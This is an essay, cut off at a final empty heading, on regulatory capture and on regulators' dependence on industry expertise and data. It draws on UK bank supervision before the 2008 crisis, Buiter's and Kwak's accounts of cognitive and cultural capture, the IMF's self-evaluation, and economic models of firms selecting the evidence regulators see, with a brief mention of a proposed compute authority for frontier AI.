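# Cognitive capture and dependence on industry expertise in international technical regulation

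## What technical regulators need from the firms they regulate

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, steadily shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In the familiar version, officials act out of self-interest, influenced by bribes, budgets or the hope of a good job later. Since the financial crisis of 2007–2009, researchers have paid more attention to officials who take no bribes yet regulate much as the industry would like. Some of these officials may have come to share the industry's outlook, while others may have only the facts that firms give them. The worry is greatest in technical industries such as banking, telecommunications and artificial intelligence (AI), where a firm usually knows far more about its products than the state does.

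British bank supervision just before the crisis is a clear example of the problem. Banks must hold capital, roughly their shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. To calculate the required amount, a bank multiplies each loan by a *risk weight*, a percentage that is higher for riskier loans, and takes 8% of the total. The old international rules set the weights in a short list, with 100% for a company loan and 50% for a home mortgage, so a £100 million company loan needed £8 million of capital. The new rules, Basel II, let a large bank calculate its own weights with *internal models*, statistical models that drew on databases of past losses, if its supervisor approved them. If the bank's model gave that same loan a weight of 30%, the required capital fell to £2.4 million.

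Britain's supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), described how it handled these requests in *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), its own report on the failure of RBS, which ran out of funding in October 2008 and needed emergency money from the Bank of England. A bank of that size could have more than a hundred models. The FSA's specialists picked a few of the most important for close study and treated them as "a window into compliance across the whole bank". They visited the bank, examined the models and checked whether senior managers understood them. The supervisors then made a recommendation to an internal committee, which could approve the request, approve it with conditions or reject it. The FSA's review team knew of no outright rejections.

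One shouldn't read too much into that, because approvals of the advanced approach always came with conditions, and in October 2007 the FSA told RBS to resolve some high-priority issues before it could have approval at all. The more important problem was the standard itself, Basel II. Checking whether models met it took up a large share of the risk specialists' time for two years, and the FSA later concluded that this work had done nothing significant to make RBS or any other major bank safer, because Basel II never addressed whether banks had enough capital overall.

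### Data, models, tests, words and people

Only a bank knows which of its borrowers stopped paying and how much it got back from them. A supervisor can order the bank to hand over its records, but they may be inaccurate or incomplete. When the review team tried to estimate RBS's liquidity as of August 2008, it judged that the bank had not accurately reported its off-balance-sheet commitments, which are promises to lend that do not yet appear among its loans. RBS could not give the team the figures for one class of exposures.

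A supervisor could in principle build its own model to rival a bank's, but it would need the same data and a team for each bank. The FSA had about six supervisors for RBS, so it also relied on the bank's own tests. In 2005 the supervisors identified the size and growth of RBS's commercial property lending as a key risk and considered a cap on its commercial lending. They decided that growth was a matter for the bank's board, and asked RBS to run better stress tests, which calculate what a bank would lose in a severe downturn.

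Regulators pick up firms' vocabulary along with their models. According to the FSA, many investors and analysts before the crisis accepted banks' increased borrowing against the same capital as "balance sheet efficiency". An official who adopts that phrase has partly conceded that the extra borrowing is desirable before any argument starts. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of studies mostly of American agencies, count vocabularies among the ways an industry can shape how officials think.

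Regulators also depend on firms for skilled staff. Someone who can analyse a credit model can usually earn more at a bank, and may well have learned to do it at one. Regulators therefore hire from the industry and lose staff to it, a movement critics call the *revolving door*. They can also borrow a *seconded expert*, whom a firm lends for a time and usually goes on paying or takes back afterwards. A regulator that does neither risks lacking the skills it needs. The FSA admitted that its front-line teams never built up enough skill in capital, liquidity and trading risk.

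Academics could give regulators a second source of information, but they need the industry's data too. James Kwak, a law professor, told the online magazine ProMarket that this need probably sways them more than the industry's money at times. He also cited Gary Gensler, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator, in Barack Obama's first term. Gensler said that 95% of his meetings were with banks and industry associations. Igan and Lambert (2019) argue in *Bank Lobbying* that complexity makes all this worse, because legislators and regulators then need information and expert opinion that lobbyists are ready to supply. The *expertise gap* is the difference between what firms know about their technology and what the regulator can find out or check unaided.

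The gap depends partly on what a regulator spends. In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB) began a review of the internal models at the banks it supervises directly. Banks need a supervisor's permission to use such models, as the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models* explains, so the review largely re-examined models that supervisors had already approved. The ECB (2021) reported 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and more than 5,000 findings for the banks to correct. The review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total of their loans weighted by risk, by €275 billion, which at 8% means another €22 billion of required capital. Even so, the inspectors looked only at the most material credit-risk models, according to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models*. A determined supervisor can therefore find thousands of faults that earlier supervisors had either let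 through or allowed to build up.

### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the state designs and runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. In his account, only the state can compel people, and an industry with enough political influence will try to use that power to get subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes or fix prices.

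One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found looser limits where farms had many trucks, where railway hauls were long and trucks competed with them less well, and where more of the roads were good. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

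Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that voters put up with such rules because they have little reason to study them, while the firms have a great deal at stake and can offer politicians donations, fund-raising and jobs. They also note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, and that much of his truck evidence fits an innocent explanation, since thinly populated states tend to have long railway hauls and can let heavy trucks on the road at less risk.

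In Stigler's account, politicians and officials respond to votes, money and jobs, and nobody has to be ignorant or mistaken for capture to occur. Capture through self-interest is called *material capture*. Igan and Lambert stress that it need not involve corruption, since most of these inducements are legal.

*Cognitive capture* is different because officials sincerely come to see problems as the industry does. Kwak calls a close variant "cultural capture" and traces it to group identity, status and social ties. He told ProMarket that he got the idea from watching financial regulators before the crisis, many of whom probably believed that deregulation was right. Igan and Lambert describe a similar "intellectual capture" and concede that it is hard, if not impossible, to assess.

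*Information dependence* means reliance on facts, data or analysis that only the regulated firms can supply. It does not involve any change in the regulator's views. An FSA specialist who distrusted every banker she met could still have had only the bank's loss records to work from.

Carpenter and Moss set a high standard of evidence for a charge of capture. The accuser must give an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of it. They apply the same standard to cultural capture. Kwak, by contrast, sees cultural capture more as an outcome than a strategy.

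The FSA's failure over RBS would probably not meet that standard. The FSA put much of the blame on a worldwide consensus, among officials as well as bankers, that financial innovation had made the system more stable. It also described steady political pressure. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then finance minister, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". When Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained that the FSA was heavy-handed, its chairman replied that only six people supervised the bank HSBC. This evidence is not enough to tell whether the banks set out to produce this result, and the FSA was writing about its own mistakes.

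### Writing rules and checking firms

The FSA had little say over the capital rules it enforced. Regulators and central bankers from many countries negotiated them in Basel, the European Union turned them into law, and the FSA's board formally approved adding them to its rulebook. Writing such rules is *rule-making*. Checking that a particular firm obeys them, for instance by deciding whether RBS's model meets the Basel standard, is *supervision*.

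Regulators learn from firms differently when they write rules than when they supervise. A rule-maker hears from many firms with partly conflicting interests and can publish what they tell it. A supervisor deals with one firm for years, working from confidential records. But a bad rule affects every bank in every country that adopts it, while a supervisor's misjudgement affects one bank.

Much technical rule-making now happens in *transnational bodies*, which are made up of officials, firms or both and write rules that many countries use. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote the capital rules in the RBS case. Central bank governors from ten countries set it up in 1974, and it now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, as the Polish financial supervisor KNF notes in *International organizations* (2026). All are central banks or bank supervisors, and the banks they supervise have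 no seats. Under its charter, the committee's decisions have no legal force. It decides by consensus, asks the governors and heads of supervision to endorse major decisions, and posts public comments on its proposals online, according to its *Policy development and implementation review*. Members still expect each other to apply the standards in full, and countries outside the committee adopt them too, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out.

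Telecommunications has several such bodies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose member states make treaties, above all on the use of radio frequencies, though companies can join its technical work. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) writes standards for Europe, and its members include both companies and public authorities. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) joins ETSI with its counterparts in Asia and North America. Since 1998 engineers, most of them from equipment makers and network operators, have met there to write the specifications for mobile networks from 3G onwards. In Basel, by contrast, officials write the rules and consult the firms.

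A *compute authority* is a proposed international body that could limit, license or pause the use of large amounts of AI computing power. Companies need this much computing power to train *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The authority's officials would have to judge what a given amount of computing can produce, and the companies that train the models hold much of the knowledge they would need.

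### Three views of the reliance

People who accept all of this still disagree about what it does to regulation. Their positions come down to three:

1. Officials come to think like the industry, and regulate accordingly in good faith.
2. Dependence on information is enough by itself, because even a sceptical official can only decide on what the firms supply.
3. The reliance is mostly legitimate, since workable rules need industry knowledge, and critics diagnose capture too freely, often from nothing more than an outcome that suits the firms.

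An important question is whether officials' beliefs affect their decisions. If officials who used to work in industry decide differently from colleagues who have the same files but no industry background, outlook matters. If both groups decide alike, the files more likely explain the decisions. Another dispute is whether rules that draw on firms' models and engineers are simply better informed or cost the firms less than the risks justify. Telling which requires some measure from outside the firms. Scholars also disagree about intent, which Carpenter and Moss require proof of but Kwak's account does not.

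The remedies also conflict. People who blame regulators' outlook will want to change whom regulators hire and meet. That does not help officials who lack data. For them, the remedy is for the state to collect data and run tests itself, whatever the cost. People who think reliance on industry is legitimate will ask whether either remedy drives out the expertise that made the rules workable.

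## The first view: regulators come to think like the industry

In August 2008, a few weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, Willem Buiter (2008) told central bankers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual Jackson Hole conference that Wall Street had captured the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank. Buiter, an economist who had once helped to set British interest rates, argued that the Fed's officials were "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the firms they supervised. He called this cognitive regulatory capture, and did not accuse anyone of taking money.

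Part of Buiter's evidence came from the terms of the Fed's emergency lending. In March 2008 the Fed offered to lend securities dealers up to $200 billion of Treasury securities and to accept harder-to-sell assets as collateral. It valued those assets at the price set by the dealer's own agent, a clearing bank, minus a standard margin. Buiter thought this invited dealers to hand over their worst assets at inflated prices. The same month the Fed agreed to lend $29 billion against the most toxic assets of Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank that JPMorgan Chase was buying. JPMorgan would bear only the first $1 billion of losses on those assets, and Bear Stearns's shareholders still got $10 a share. Buiter argued that the Fed had obviously better options, such as punitive prices or tighter regulation in return for its help. He believed it passed them over because "the Fed listens to Wall Street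 and believes what it hears".

He also thought that the Fed's interest rate cuts, totalling 3.25 percentage points in a year, were excessive. He put most emphasis on the 0.75-point cut that the Fed made at an unscheduled meeting on 21 January 2008, a US public holiday on which European share prices fell sharply. Buiter could find no other news to explain the decision. He added that the French bank Société Générale may have caused the fall by selling off a rogue trader's positions.

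Buiter admitted that rate cuts alone prove little. Falling share prices make households poorer and companies more cautious, so a central bank with no sympathy for Wall Street would also cut rates. But he judged that the Fed had cut by more than these effects could justify. Lehman's collapse in September weakened that part of his case, because it set off a worldwide liquidity crisis and showed that the danger Wall Street had warned of was real. His complaint about collateral holds up better, though a central bank with no means of valuing such assets might have relied on the clearing banks without believing them. Buiter partly allowed for this when he wrote that the Fed believes Wall Street, or at any rate acts as if it does.

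Few participants seemed to support him, according to a Wall Street Journal blog quoted in the Tax Justice Network's *Fireworks at Jackson Hole* (2008). But the idea soon had a prominent supporter in Adair Turner, who became chairman of the FSA that autumn. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) reports that Turner talked about "cognitive capture" in a 2010 interview with staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the crisis. He meant that supervisors tend to do "problem solving" with a bank instead of enforcing the rules they already have. The FSA's own staff had done something like this in 2005, when they asked RBS for better stress tests instead of capping its lending. Supervisors who work this way may be conscientious, but they treat the bank's difficulties as problems to solve together with the bank.

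### Identity, status and relationships

Buiter said he preferred a social-psychological explanation of the osmosis to one about money, but he did not say how it works. The law professor James Kwak tried to explain the process.

He starts with a 1992 lawsuit in which Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, arguing that the late fees on her credit card broke state law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. Under federal law, that made the fees subject only to the rules of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business because those rules suited it. Twenty-five states backed Smiley and fifteen backed the bank. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, and Citibank won.

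Kwak accepts that an honest official could have taken the OCC's side, since freeing banks from fifty sets of fee limits might make credit cheaper. He finds it harder to explain why, for two decades, American regulators generally chose the answer the banks wanted on contested questions like this one. In 2003 the OCC proposed to shield national banks from still more state law and received over 2,700 letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the agency did not change its position on the main point.

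Economists usually assume that officials pursue either their own income or the policies they consciously favour. Kwak adds influences that should not affect either kind of official. He takes them from experiments in which people have neither a financial reason nor evidence to justify how they behave.

One of these influences is identity. Researchers sort volunteers into groups, at random or by some trivial feature, and have them share out money. The volunteers give more to members of their own group, reward them more readily and punish them less. The Swiss army provided a more realistic test because it assigned trainee officers to platoons at random. The trainees showed more trust and trustworthiness towards members of their own platoon than towards other trainees.

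A purely rational official would ignore group labels, since they have no bearing on whether an argument is sound or on what she earns. Kwak thinks real officials tend to trust whichever side feels like their own, which in finance is usually the industry. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials were often dealing with people who had once held jobs like theirs.

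An official's idea of her job also matters. Kwak draws on the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who argue that people get satisfaction from acting as members of their group are supposed to act. An official who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will be receptive to the claim that late fees make credit cheaper, while one who sees herself as the defender of ordinary people against big companies will not, even if both want those people to be better off. Until 2010, protecting bank customers was not the main job of any federal agency. When staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau first visited one large institution, an executive from another office mistook the institution's own regulator for a member of their team. The regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak suggests that the Environmental Protection Agency is different because most people who join it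 want to protect the environment from industry.

Kwak also cites an experiment in which Asian-American women did better or worse on a maths test depending on whether the researchers had subtly reminded them of their ethnicity or their sex. Such priming experiments have often failed to replicate, so this one deserves less weight than the others.

Status has the most influence on people who can't judge a question for themselves. Kwak's example is the decision to let banks calculate their required capital with statistical models. The old fixed risk weights were widely known to be wrong. The new approach was largely untested in practice, but famous economists, some of them Nobel laureates, supported it, and officials who couldn't follow the mathematics had to go by reputation.

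In one experiment on status, researchers gave volunteers a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars", supposedly for their scores but in effect at random. The volunteers then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Stars got better offers. In other experiments, high-status players got better deals in a market even when everyone could see that their status was due to chance. In a charity experiment, low-status players tended to follow when a high-status player gave first, and high-status players followed low-status ones less often.

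Kwak thinks bankers' wealth gave their arguments about capital rules a good deal of weight with officials before the crisis, although it would have given them none if officials were rational in the economists' sense. Officials in New York and Washington saw how much bankers earned, and films and books had made finance glamorous. At the peak of the boom, 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work went into finance. Kwak concedes that academic endorsement may be a fair guide to whether a theory is right, so deferring to an economist's reputation differs from deferring to a banker's wealth. His own example is therefore ambiguous, because an official who deferred to Nobel laureates on bank models may have been dazzled or may have made a sensible judgment that turned out to be wrong.

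The influence of relationships is the most familiar. The finance blogger Steve Randy Waldman felt more sympathetic to Treasury officials after meeting them in 2009, and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little". Kwak, who went to a similar meeting a few months later, notes that the only material benefit was cookies. He supports this with a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another who could take advantage. People cooperated less when their partners couldn't see what they had done. The pairs kept changing and were often anonymous, so nobody could build a reputation that would help them later. It seems the players cared what a stranger thought of them. Outside the laboratory, supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind them, who could watch them work, unless their shifts rarely overlapped.

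Kwak thinks that, contrary to the usual assumptions, bankers can influence even an official who wants no job in banking and has nothing to gain from their good opinion. He thinks the industry benefits most from this because its people keep showing up. Consumer groups were heard while Congress debated the financial reforms of 2009 and 2010, but once the agencies began writing the detailed rules, nearly all of Gary Gensler's meetings were with the industry, by his own estimate. Regulators can also have social ties to the industry before they take the job. An employee of the agency that inspected offshore oil platforms from Lake Charles, Louisiana, said that almost all its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had been friends with the crews all their lives.

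None of the people in these experiments was a regulator at work. Most were volunteers making small decisions in a few minutes, and the researchers mostly measured generosity and trust. Kwak, not the researchers, extends the results to an official weighing a technical argument over months. The findings on imitation come closest to that situation. The rest show that such influences exist, but give little indication of how strong they are when an official has a lot of evidence to consider.

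### Where the effect should be strongest

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where officials and industry people resemble each other and mix socially, and where the industry has high status and a social purpose that officials can identify with. It should also matter more on technically complex questions, when it is unclear who gains from each option. An official who cannot settle such a question on its merits relies on cues about whom to trust. Officials at understaffed agencies will do so more often.

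On Kwak's account, an official could have every document she needs and still lean towards the industry because she cannot tell which of two rival analyses is right. This differs from the argument that complexity leaves officials short of information.

People have always had friends and admired the rich, so he also has to explain why the effect would have grown before the crisis. He points to new products such as complex derivatives, for which old rules and decisions offered little guidance, a widening gap between bank and agency pay, and more lobbying. He adds that if the law makes bribery difficult, firms have more reason to win over officials in other ways.

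Sincere belief and self-interest can also support each other. Suppose an official sees her job as protecting ordinary people but would like to work at a bank one day. She will be uncomfortable siding with banks if she thinks they harm their customers, but not if she comes to believe that free markets help everyone. Kwak expects such beliefs to be harder to change than a decision bought with a bribe. A corrupt official will change sides for a better offer, while one who has adopted an idea partly for its prestige may not know why she holds it.

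### Testimony from inside

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from institutions that examined themselves after the crisis. In spring 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of Wall Street's banks, asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor and former investment banker, to review its supervision. Dudley gave him a team of eight senior staff, according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed Secret Recordings and Culture Clash* (2014). When the New York Fed first hired Beim, in 1997, he advised it to spend more time understanding the banks' businesses and to monitor them continuously instead of examining them once at the end of the year. The advice was reasonable, but it also meant that supervisors and bankers would see more of each other.

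Beim described the 2009 inquiry to a U.S. Senate subcommittee in November 2014. He said that the report was largely in the words of the staff and witnesses, concentrated on culture, and was "the Fed looking at itself" (*Senate Hearing 113-570*). Robert Hockett, a Cornell law professor who had worked at the New York Fed, testified that its general counsel repeatedly cited the report and admitted that groupthink had been a problem. Beim doubted that much had changed. He thought that secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a former examiner, illustrated many of the faults he had found in 2009.

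Beim's explanation of these faults mixes motives that Kwak keeps apart. He said that regulators and bankers "form a community" whose members know and talk about each other, which is close to Kwak's account. But he mostly blamed job prospects. Few supervisors join the bank they supervised, he said, but a bright one can expect an offer from some bank, and that inevitably affects how she treats the one she supervises. He wanted to bar supervisors from joining any bank for three years, partly to make them decide whether they were bankers or regulators.

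Before Beim testified, Dudley had told the senators that the revolving door was the wrong description, since his supervisors had served for more than nine years on average. That is a fair answer to the charge that they were only passing through, but a weaker one to Kwak, since people who stay have more time to form relationships. Hockett had seen nothing like capture himself, and the New York Fed had even published his plan for relieving indebted homeowners, a plan the banking industry hated. But he had never worked in bank examination, and he said that friends and colleagues in the Fed had told him stories much like Segarra's.

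The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and advises governments but does not supervise banks, had a similar review. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examines whether the IMF identified the growing risks and warned its members between 2004 and 2007. The evaluators read internal and published documents and interviewed staff, board members, national officials and private financial firms. They concluded that the IMF had given few clear warnings and had largely endorsed American and British policies and financial practices. Its main message was still optimistic in April 2007.

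The evaluators attributed this partly to groupthink among a close-knit group of macroeconomists, who believed that market discipline would keep large banks out of serious trouble. Staff were also uncomfortable challenging the authorities of rich countries, who had better access to banking data and many highly qualified economists. The IMF was "sometimes in awe of" these authorities' reputation, which the evaluators called "perhaps a case of intellectual capture". The IMF was in awe of central banks and governments rather than banks, but if those authorities had already absorbed the bankers' optimism, as Buiter and Kwak believe, the IMF adopted it through them.

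The evaluation's findings on data are especially useful to the first view. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that missing information was a problem but not a core reason for the failure. Staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth and borrowing. In April 2008 the IMF estimated the financial sector's losses without any additional access to data, and poor data on some emerging markets had not stopped it from warning about risks there. Its own chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, had told the Jackson Hole conference in 2005 that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Kwak recalls that the Fed's vice chairman and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised Rajan.

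IMF staff (2011) disputed much of this in a formal reply. They said that missing data, such as on banks' off-balance-sheet exposures and the links between institutions, had severely hampered them. With better data, they said, they might have seen whether securitisation, the bundling of loans into securities, was spreading risk or concentrating it. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation", and pointed out that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also missed the crisis. The few experts the evaluators credited with foresight were mostly macroeconomists with American or British doctorates, much like the IMF's own staff.

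Several senior staff also told interviewers that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", and many thought there were limits to how far they could criticise the largest shareholders. Keeping quiet out of fear is different from coming to share someone's outlook. The evaluation is strong evidence of deference, but it does not clearly separate sincere deference from deference out of caution.

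### Kwak's concession

Kwak does not claim he can make that separation either. In most cases, he writes, it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined a decision, because there are always several explanations for why someone holds a belief. Laboratory researchers can isolate one motive at a time, but he thought this unlikely to be practical for regulatory policy. Others, however, have since surveyed Dutch supervisors on how far they identify with the financial sector. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, he admitted that the hard part of writing the chapter was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". He also does not treat cultural capture as the main cause of deregulation. He points to academic finance, which seemed to justify free markets, to conservative think tanks, which promoted them, and to presidents from Ronald Reagan on,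 who appointed officials who already believed in them.

He still gives two reasons for taking the idea seriously. First, a government that guards only against bribery and similar forms of influence leaves every other channel open, and firms have every incentive to use them. Second, it may be right to leave those channels alone, but he thinks a government should decide this deliberately. His argument supports precaution but falls well short of the proof that stricter scholars of capture demand.

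In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) thought he had found a case that came close. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, had investigated Goldman Sachs over ABACUS, an investment built on mortgages. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue Goldman's senior executives, but his superiors disagreed. Kwak pointed to an email from the head of the team that investigated complex mortgage securities, which described people who break securities law as mostly "good people who have done one bad thing". He took this to mean that the SEC's lawyers saw the defendants as people like themselves. Kidney had warned his colleagues that they might "adopt the thinking of those sponsoring these structures".

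Kwak repeated in the same post that he "completely" conceded the difficulty of proof, and said he couldn't judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case. The email shows sympathy, but not how much it influenced the decision. Kidney's dissent is more telling because he worked for the same agency on the same investigation and wanted to charge more people. A shortage of information can't easily explain why his colleagues did not.

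## The second view: dependence on information is enough

People who hold the second view think that even if every official at a regulator were as suspicious of the industry as James Kidney was of Goldman Sachs, it would help little as long as firms still chose what the officials saw. In its strong form, the view holds that honest, sceptical regulators will often decide as the firms would like, because the firms have already selected the evidence they receive.

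### One pass out of ten

A regulator decides whether to approve new systems, half of which are unsafe. A safe system always passes the standard test, while an unsafe one passes one time in five, by luck. If each firm runs the test once, then out of 1,000 systems, all 500 safe ones and about 100 of the unsafe ones pass. A system that passes therefore has about a 17% chance (100 in 600) of being unsafe.

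Now suppose that each firm runs the test ten times and reports only passing results. An unsafe system fails all ten tests 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the firm has a pass to report in the other 89% of cases. Out of 1,000 systems, about 946 now reach the regulator with a pass, and 446 of those (47%) are unsafe. With n tests, the unsafe share is (1 − 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (2 − 0.8ⁿ), so two tests raise it to 26% and five raise it to 40%.

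A regulator who believes there was only one test still calculates 17%. His arithmetic is right, the test result is genuine, and he need not like or trust the firm any more than before.

If he knows that firms select their results, he calculates a risk of 47%, barely below the 50% he started with, so he still can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one. If he refuses anything with a risk above 20%, for example, he will now refuse every system, including the 500 safe ones. That gives him a reason to demand all ten results, and gives firms with safe systems a reason to send them. A safe system will pass all ten tests, while an unsafe one has about a one in ten million chance of doing so.

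So knowing about the selection solves the problem only if the regulator also knows how many tests were run and can insist on seeing them all. A firm that ran twenty tests on an unsafe system would expect about four passes, and could submit those four as its complete record. The regulator's one other clue is that nearly every system passes. If each system were tested once, about 600 per thousand should pass, but he is seeing 946. A regulator who deals with only three or four firms would never notice this. Whether banks selected their evidence this way has to be checked against the data on the risks they reported.

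### From paying for silence to bluffing

The economic models of regulation that followed Stigler's article mostly assumed that everybody knew everything relevant. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a working paper by Laffont and Tirole (1988), made information central. It became a standard reference after a journal published it in 1991.

Their model has a monopoly firm, an agency and Congress. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. Congress sees the firm's costs but not its technology or how hard its managers work to cut costs. An efficient firm can therefore pose as an inefficient one, put in less effort and keep the extra payment that Congress meant as compensation for effort. The agency has the time and expertise to investigate, and it sometimes finds proof of the technology. It can't forge proof, but it can hide what it finds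 and report that its search failed.

An efficient firm will pay the agency for that silence. Cash bribes are rare, so the payment is more likely to be a future job or a promise not to criticise the agency in public. Such favours cost the firm more than they are worth to the agency.

In this model, Congress knows that the agency may be hiding something, so it reduces what the firm could gain from the agency's silence. It ties the firm's payment less closely to the costs the firm saves, which also gives the firm less reason to save them. Laffont and Tirole thought that visible attempts at capture were only the "tip of the iceberg", and that rules designed to prevent them made up the larger, hidden part. They also argued that an interest group's power depends on more than what it is willing to pay. A group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation, which in this model means keeping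 Congress less informed about the industry.

The agency in this account is corrupt, or nearly so, and Carpenter and Moss class the model with those about implicit bribes. Congress is honest but has to act on reports that may have had the important part removed. In later accounts, the regulator itself is honest but has to rely on such reports.

Hakenes and Schnabel (2013), in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, do this for a bank supervisor. They took the phrase in their title from the economist Martin Hellwig, who thought that the banks' new risk models had so impressed regulators that they lost sight of the difference between the banks' interests and the public's. That is close to Kwak's explanation of the same episode. The supervisor in Hakenes and Schnabel's model, however, still sees that difference and knows that the bank chooses which evidence to present.

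The model represents a bank as an urn of green and red balls. A green ball is an argument, a study or a stress test that counts against tighter regulation, and a red ball is one that counts in favour. In the numerical example, 80% of a good bank's balls are green, compared with 20% of a bad bank's. The bank pays to draw a ball, puts it back if it is red, and draws again until it has a green one to show the supervisor. The supervisor starts out 50% sure that the bank is good, and will leave it alone if he becomes 60% sure.

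Escaping regulation is worth twenty times the average cost of a draw, so about 94% of bad banks would keep drawing until they found a green ball. Seeing a green ball therefore raises the supervisor's confidence that a bank is good only from 50% to 51.5%. This is almost the same result as in the ten-tests example, even though this supervisor understands what the banks are doing.

The supervisor can respond by accepting only arguments above a certain complexity. Complex arguments are no truer in this model, but the limit makes usable arguments scarcer, so the search takes longer. Bad banks have few green balls and give up sooner. In the example, the limit ends up where about a third of the bad banks don't search and a green ball makes the supervisor exactly 60% sure. At 60% he is indifferent between regulating the bank and leaving it alone, so listening has gained him nothing, and the banks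 have spent money on the search. Hakenes and Schnabel note that he might do better to commit in advance to ignoring the banks' arguments. He couldn't keep that commitment, because he would act on a convincing argument once he heard it.

Hakenes and Schnabel then suppose that some supervisors can't follow the hardest arguments, although the bank can. The bank may show a red ball and hope that the supervisor can't see its colour. A supervisor who cares only about the right decision will admit that he can't see it and ask for a simpler argument. They show that he then decides exactly as well as an expert would, unless the gap in skill is very wide.

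The supervisor approves arguments he doesn't understand because his next job will pay more if people think he is clever. An expert would either accept an argument or refute it, so rejecting one without refuting it would reveal that he isn't an expert. As banks become more sophisticated, they have more arguments that he can't check. In the example, the proportion of good banks among those he leaves alone falls from 60% towards 50%, the proportion he would get by picking banks at random. Hakenes and Schnabel think the risk is greatest in supervision, where one bank and its supervisor discuss that bank's own treatment.

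This model supports the second view less than it seems to. The gap in expertise does harm only when the supervisor tries to protect his reputation, so dependence alone is not enough. But this result depends on the bank always being able to find a simple argument as reliable as a complex one. A bank that wants approval for a credit model built on years of loan records may have no such argument. A supervisor who admits that he can't follow the complex one must then either refuse approval or take the bank's word.

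The paper is purely theoretical, and the FSA's record fits it only loosely, since FSA staff told RBS to fix serious problems before it could get approval.

### Learning by watching the firm

Nolan McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, makes an argument that does not depend on bluffing. His chapter *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014), in Carpenter and Moss's collection, begins with the debate over financial reform after the crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the big banks, and their opponents wanted the government to leave the industry's structure and products alone. A middle group wanted to keep the structure but give agencies more powers and more capacity to monitor it. The middle group won, and its approach shaped the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. This approach can work only if agencies can come to understand what they monitor.

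In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, his review of the collection, Philip Wallach describes McCarty's model, in which firms earn "expertise rents", an advantage from knowing more than the agency about a complex subject. A legislature that takes this into account may prefer an agency that sympathises with the firms.

Wallach doubts two of the assumptions behind these results, namely that an agency can get accurate knowledge of a rule's effects if it spends enough, and that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. The second doubt seems particularly serious for banking, since RBS could not supply figures for one class of its own exposures. If a firm doesn't understand its own risks, a regulator who follows it will adopt its mistakes as well as its preferences, and hiring more staff won't let the regulator get knowledge the firm doesn't have.

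McCarty's later article, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), avoids the first doubt by assuming that the agency can't buy knowledge at all. The firm knows what different policies would do, and the agency learns only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. McCarty finds that the more complex the policy, the closer the outcome is to what the firm prefers.

For example, an inspector might suspect that a chemical plant runs at too high a pressure. She can see what happens at the pressure the firm has chosen, but she can only guess what would happen at a lower one, which might be safer or might cause a different kind of failure. The more complicated the plant, the less reliable her guess, and the more attractive the firm's setting looks. Even if she is quite sure that the firm chose it to save money, she may not dare to change it.

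In this model, distrust also leads the firm to invest less in regulating itself. If the agency's preferences differ from the firm's, the firm fears that the agency will use the results for its own purposes. A plant that develops a better leak detector, for instance, gives the inspector the means to enforce a stricter limit. When the firm invests less, an agency that can learn only by watching it also learns less. This may be one reason a legislature would want a sympathetic agency. Kwak treats officials' sympathy for the industry as the problem, but a legislature that reasons like the one in McCarty's model might appoint sympathetic officials on purpose.

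### Too much to read

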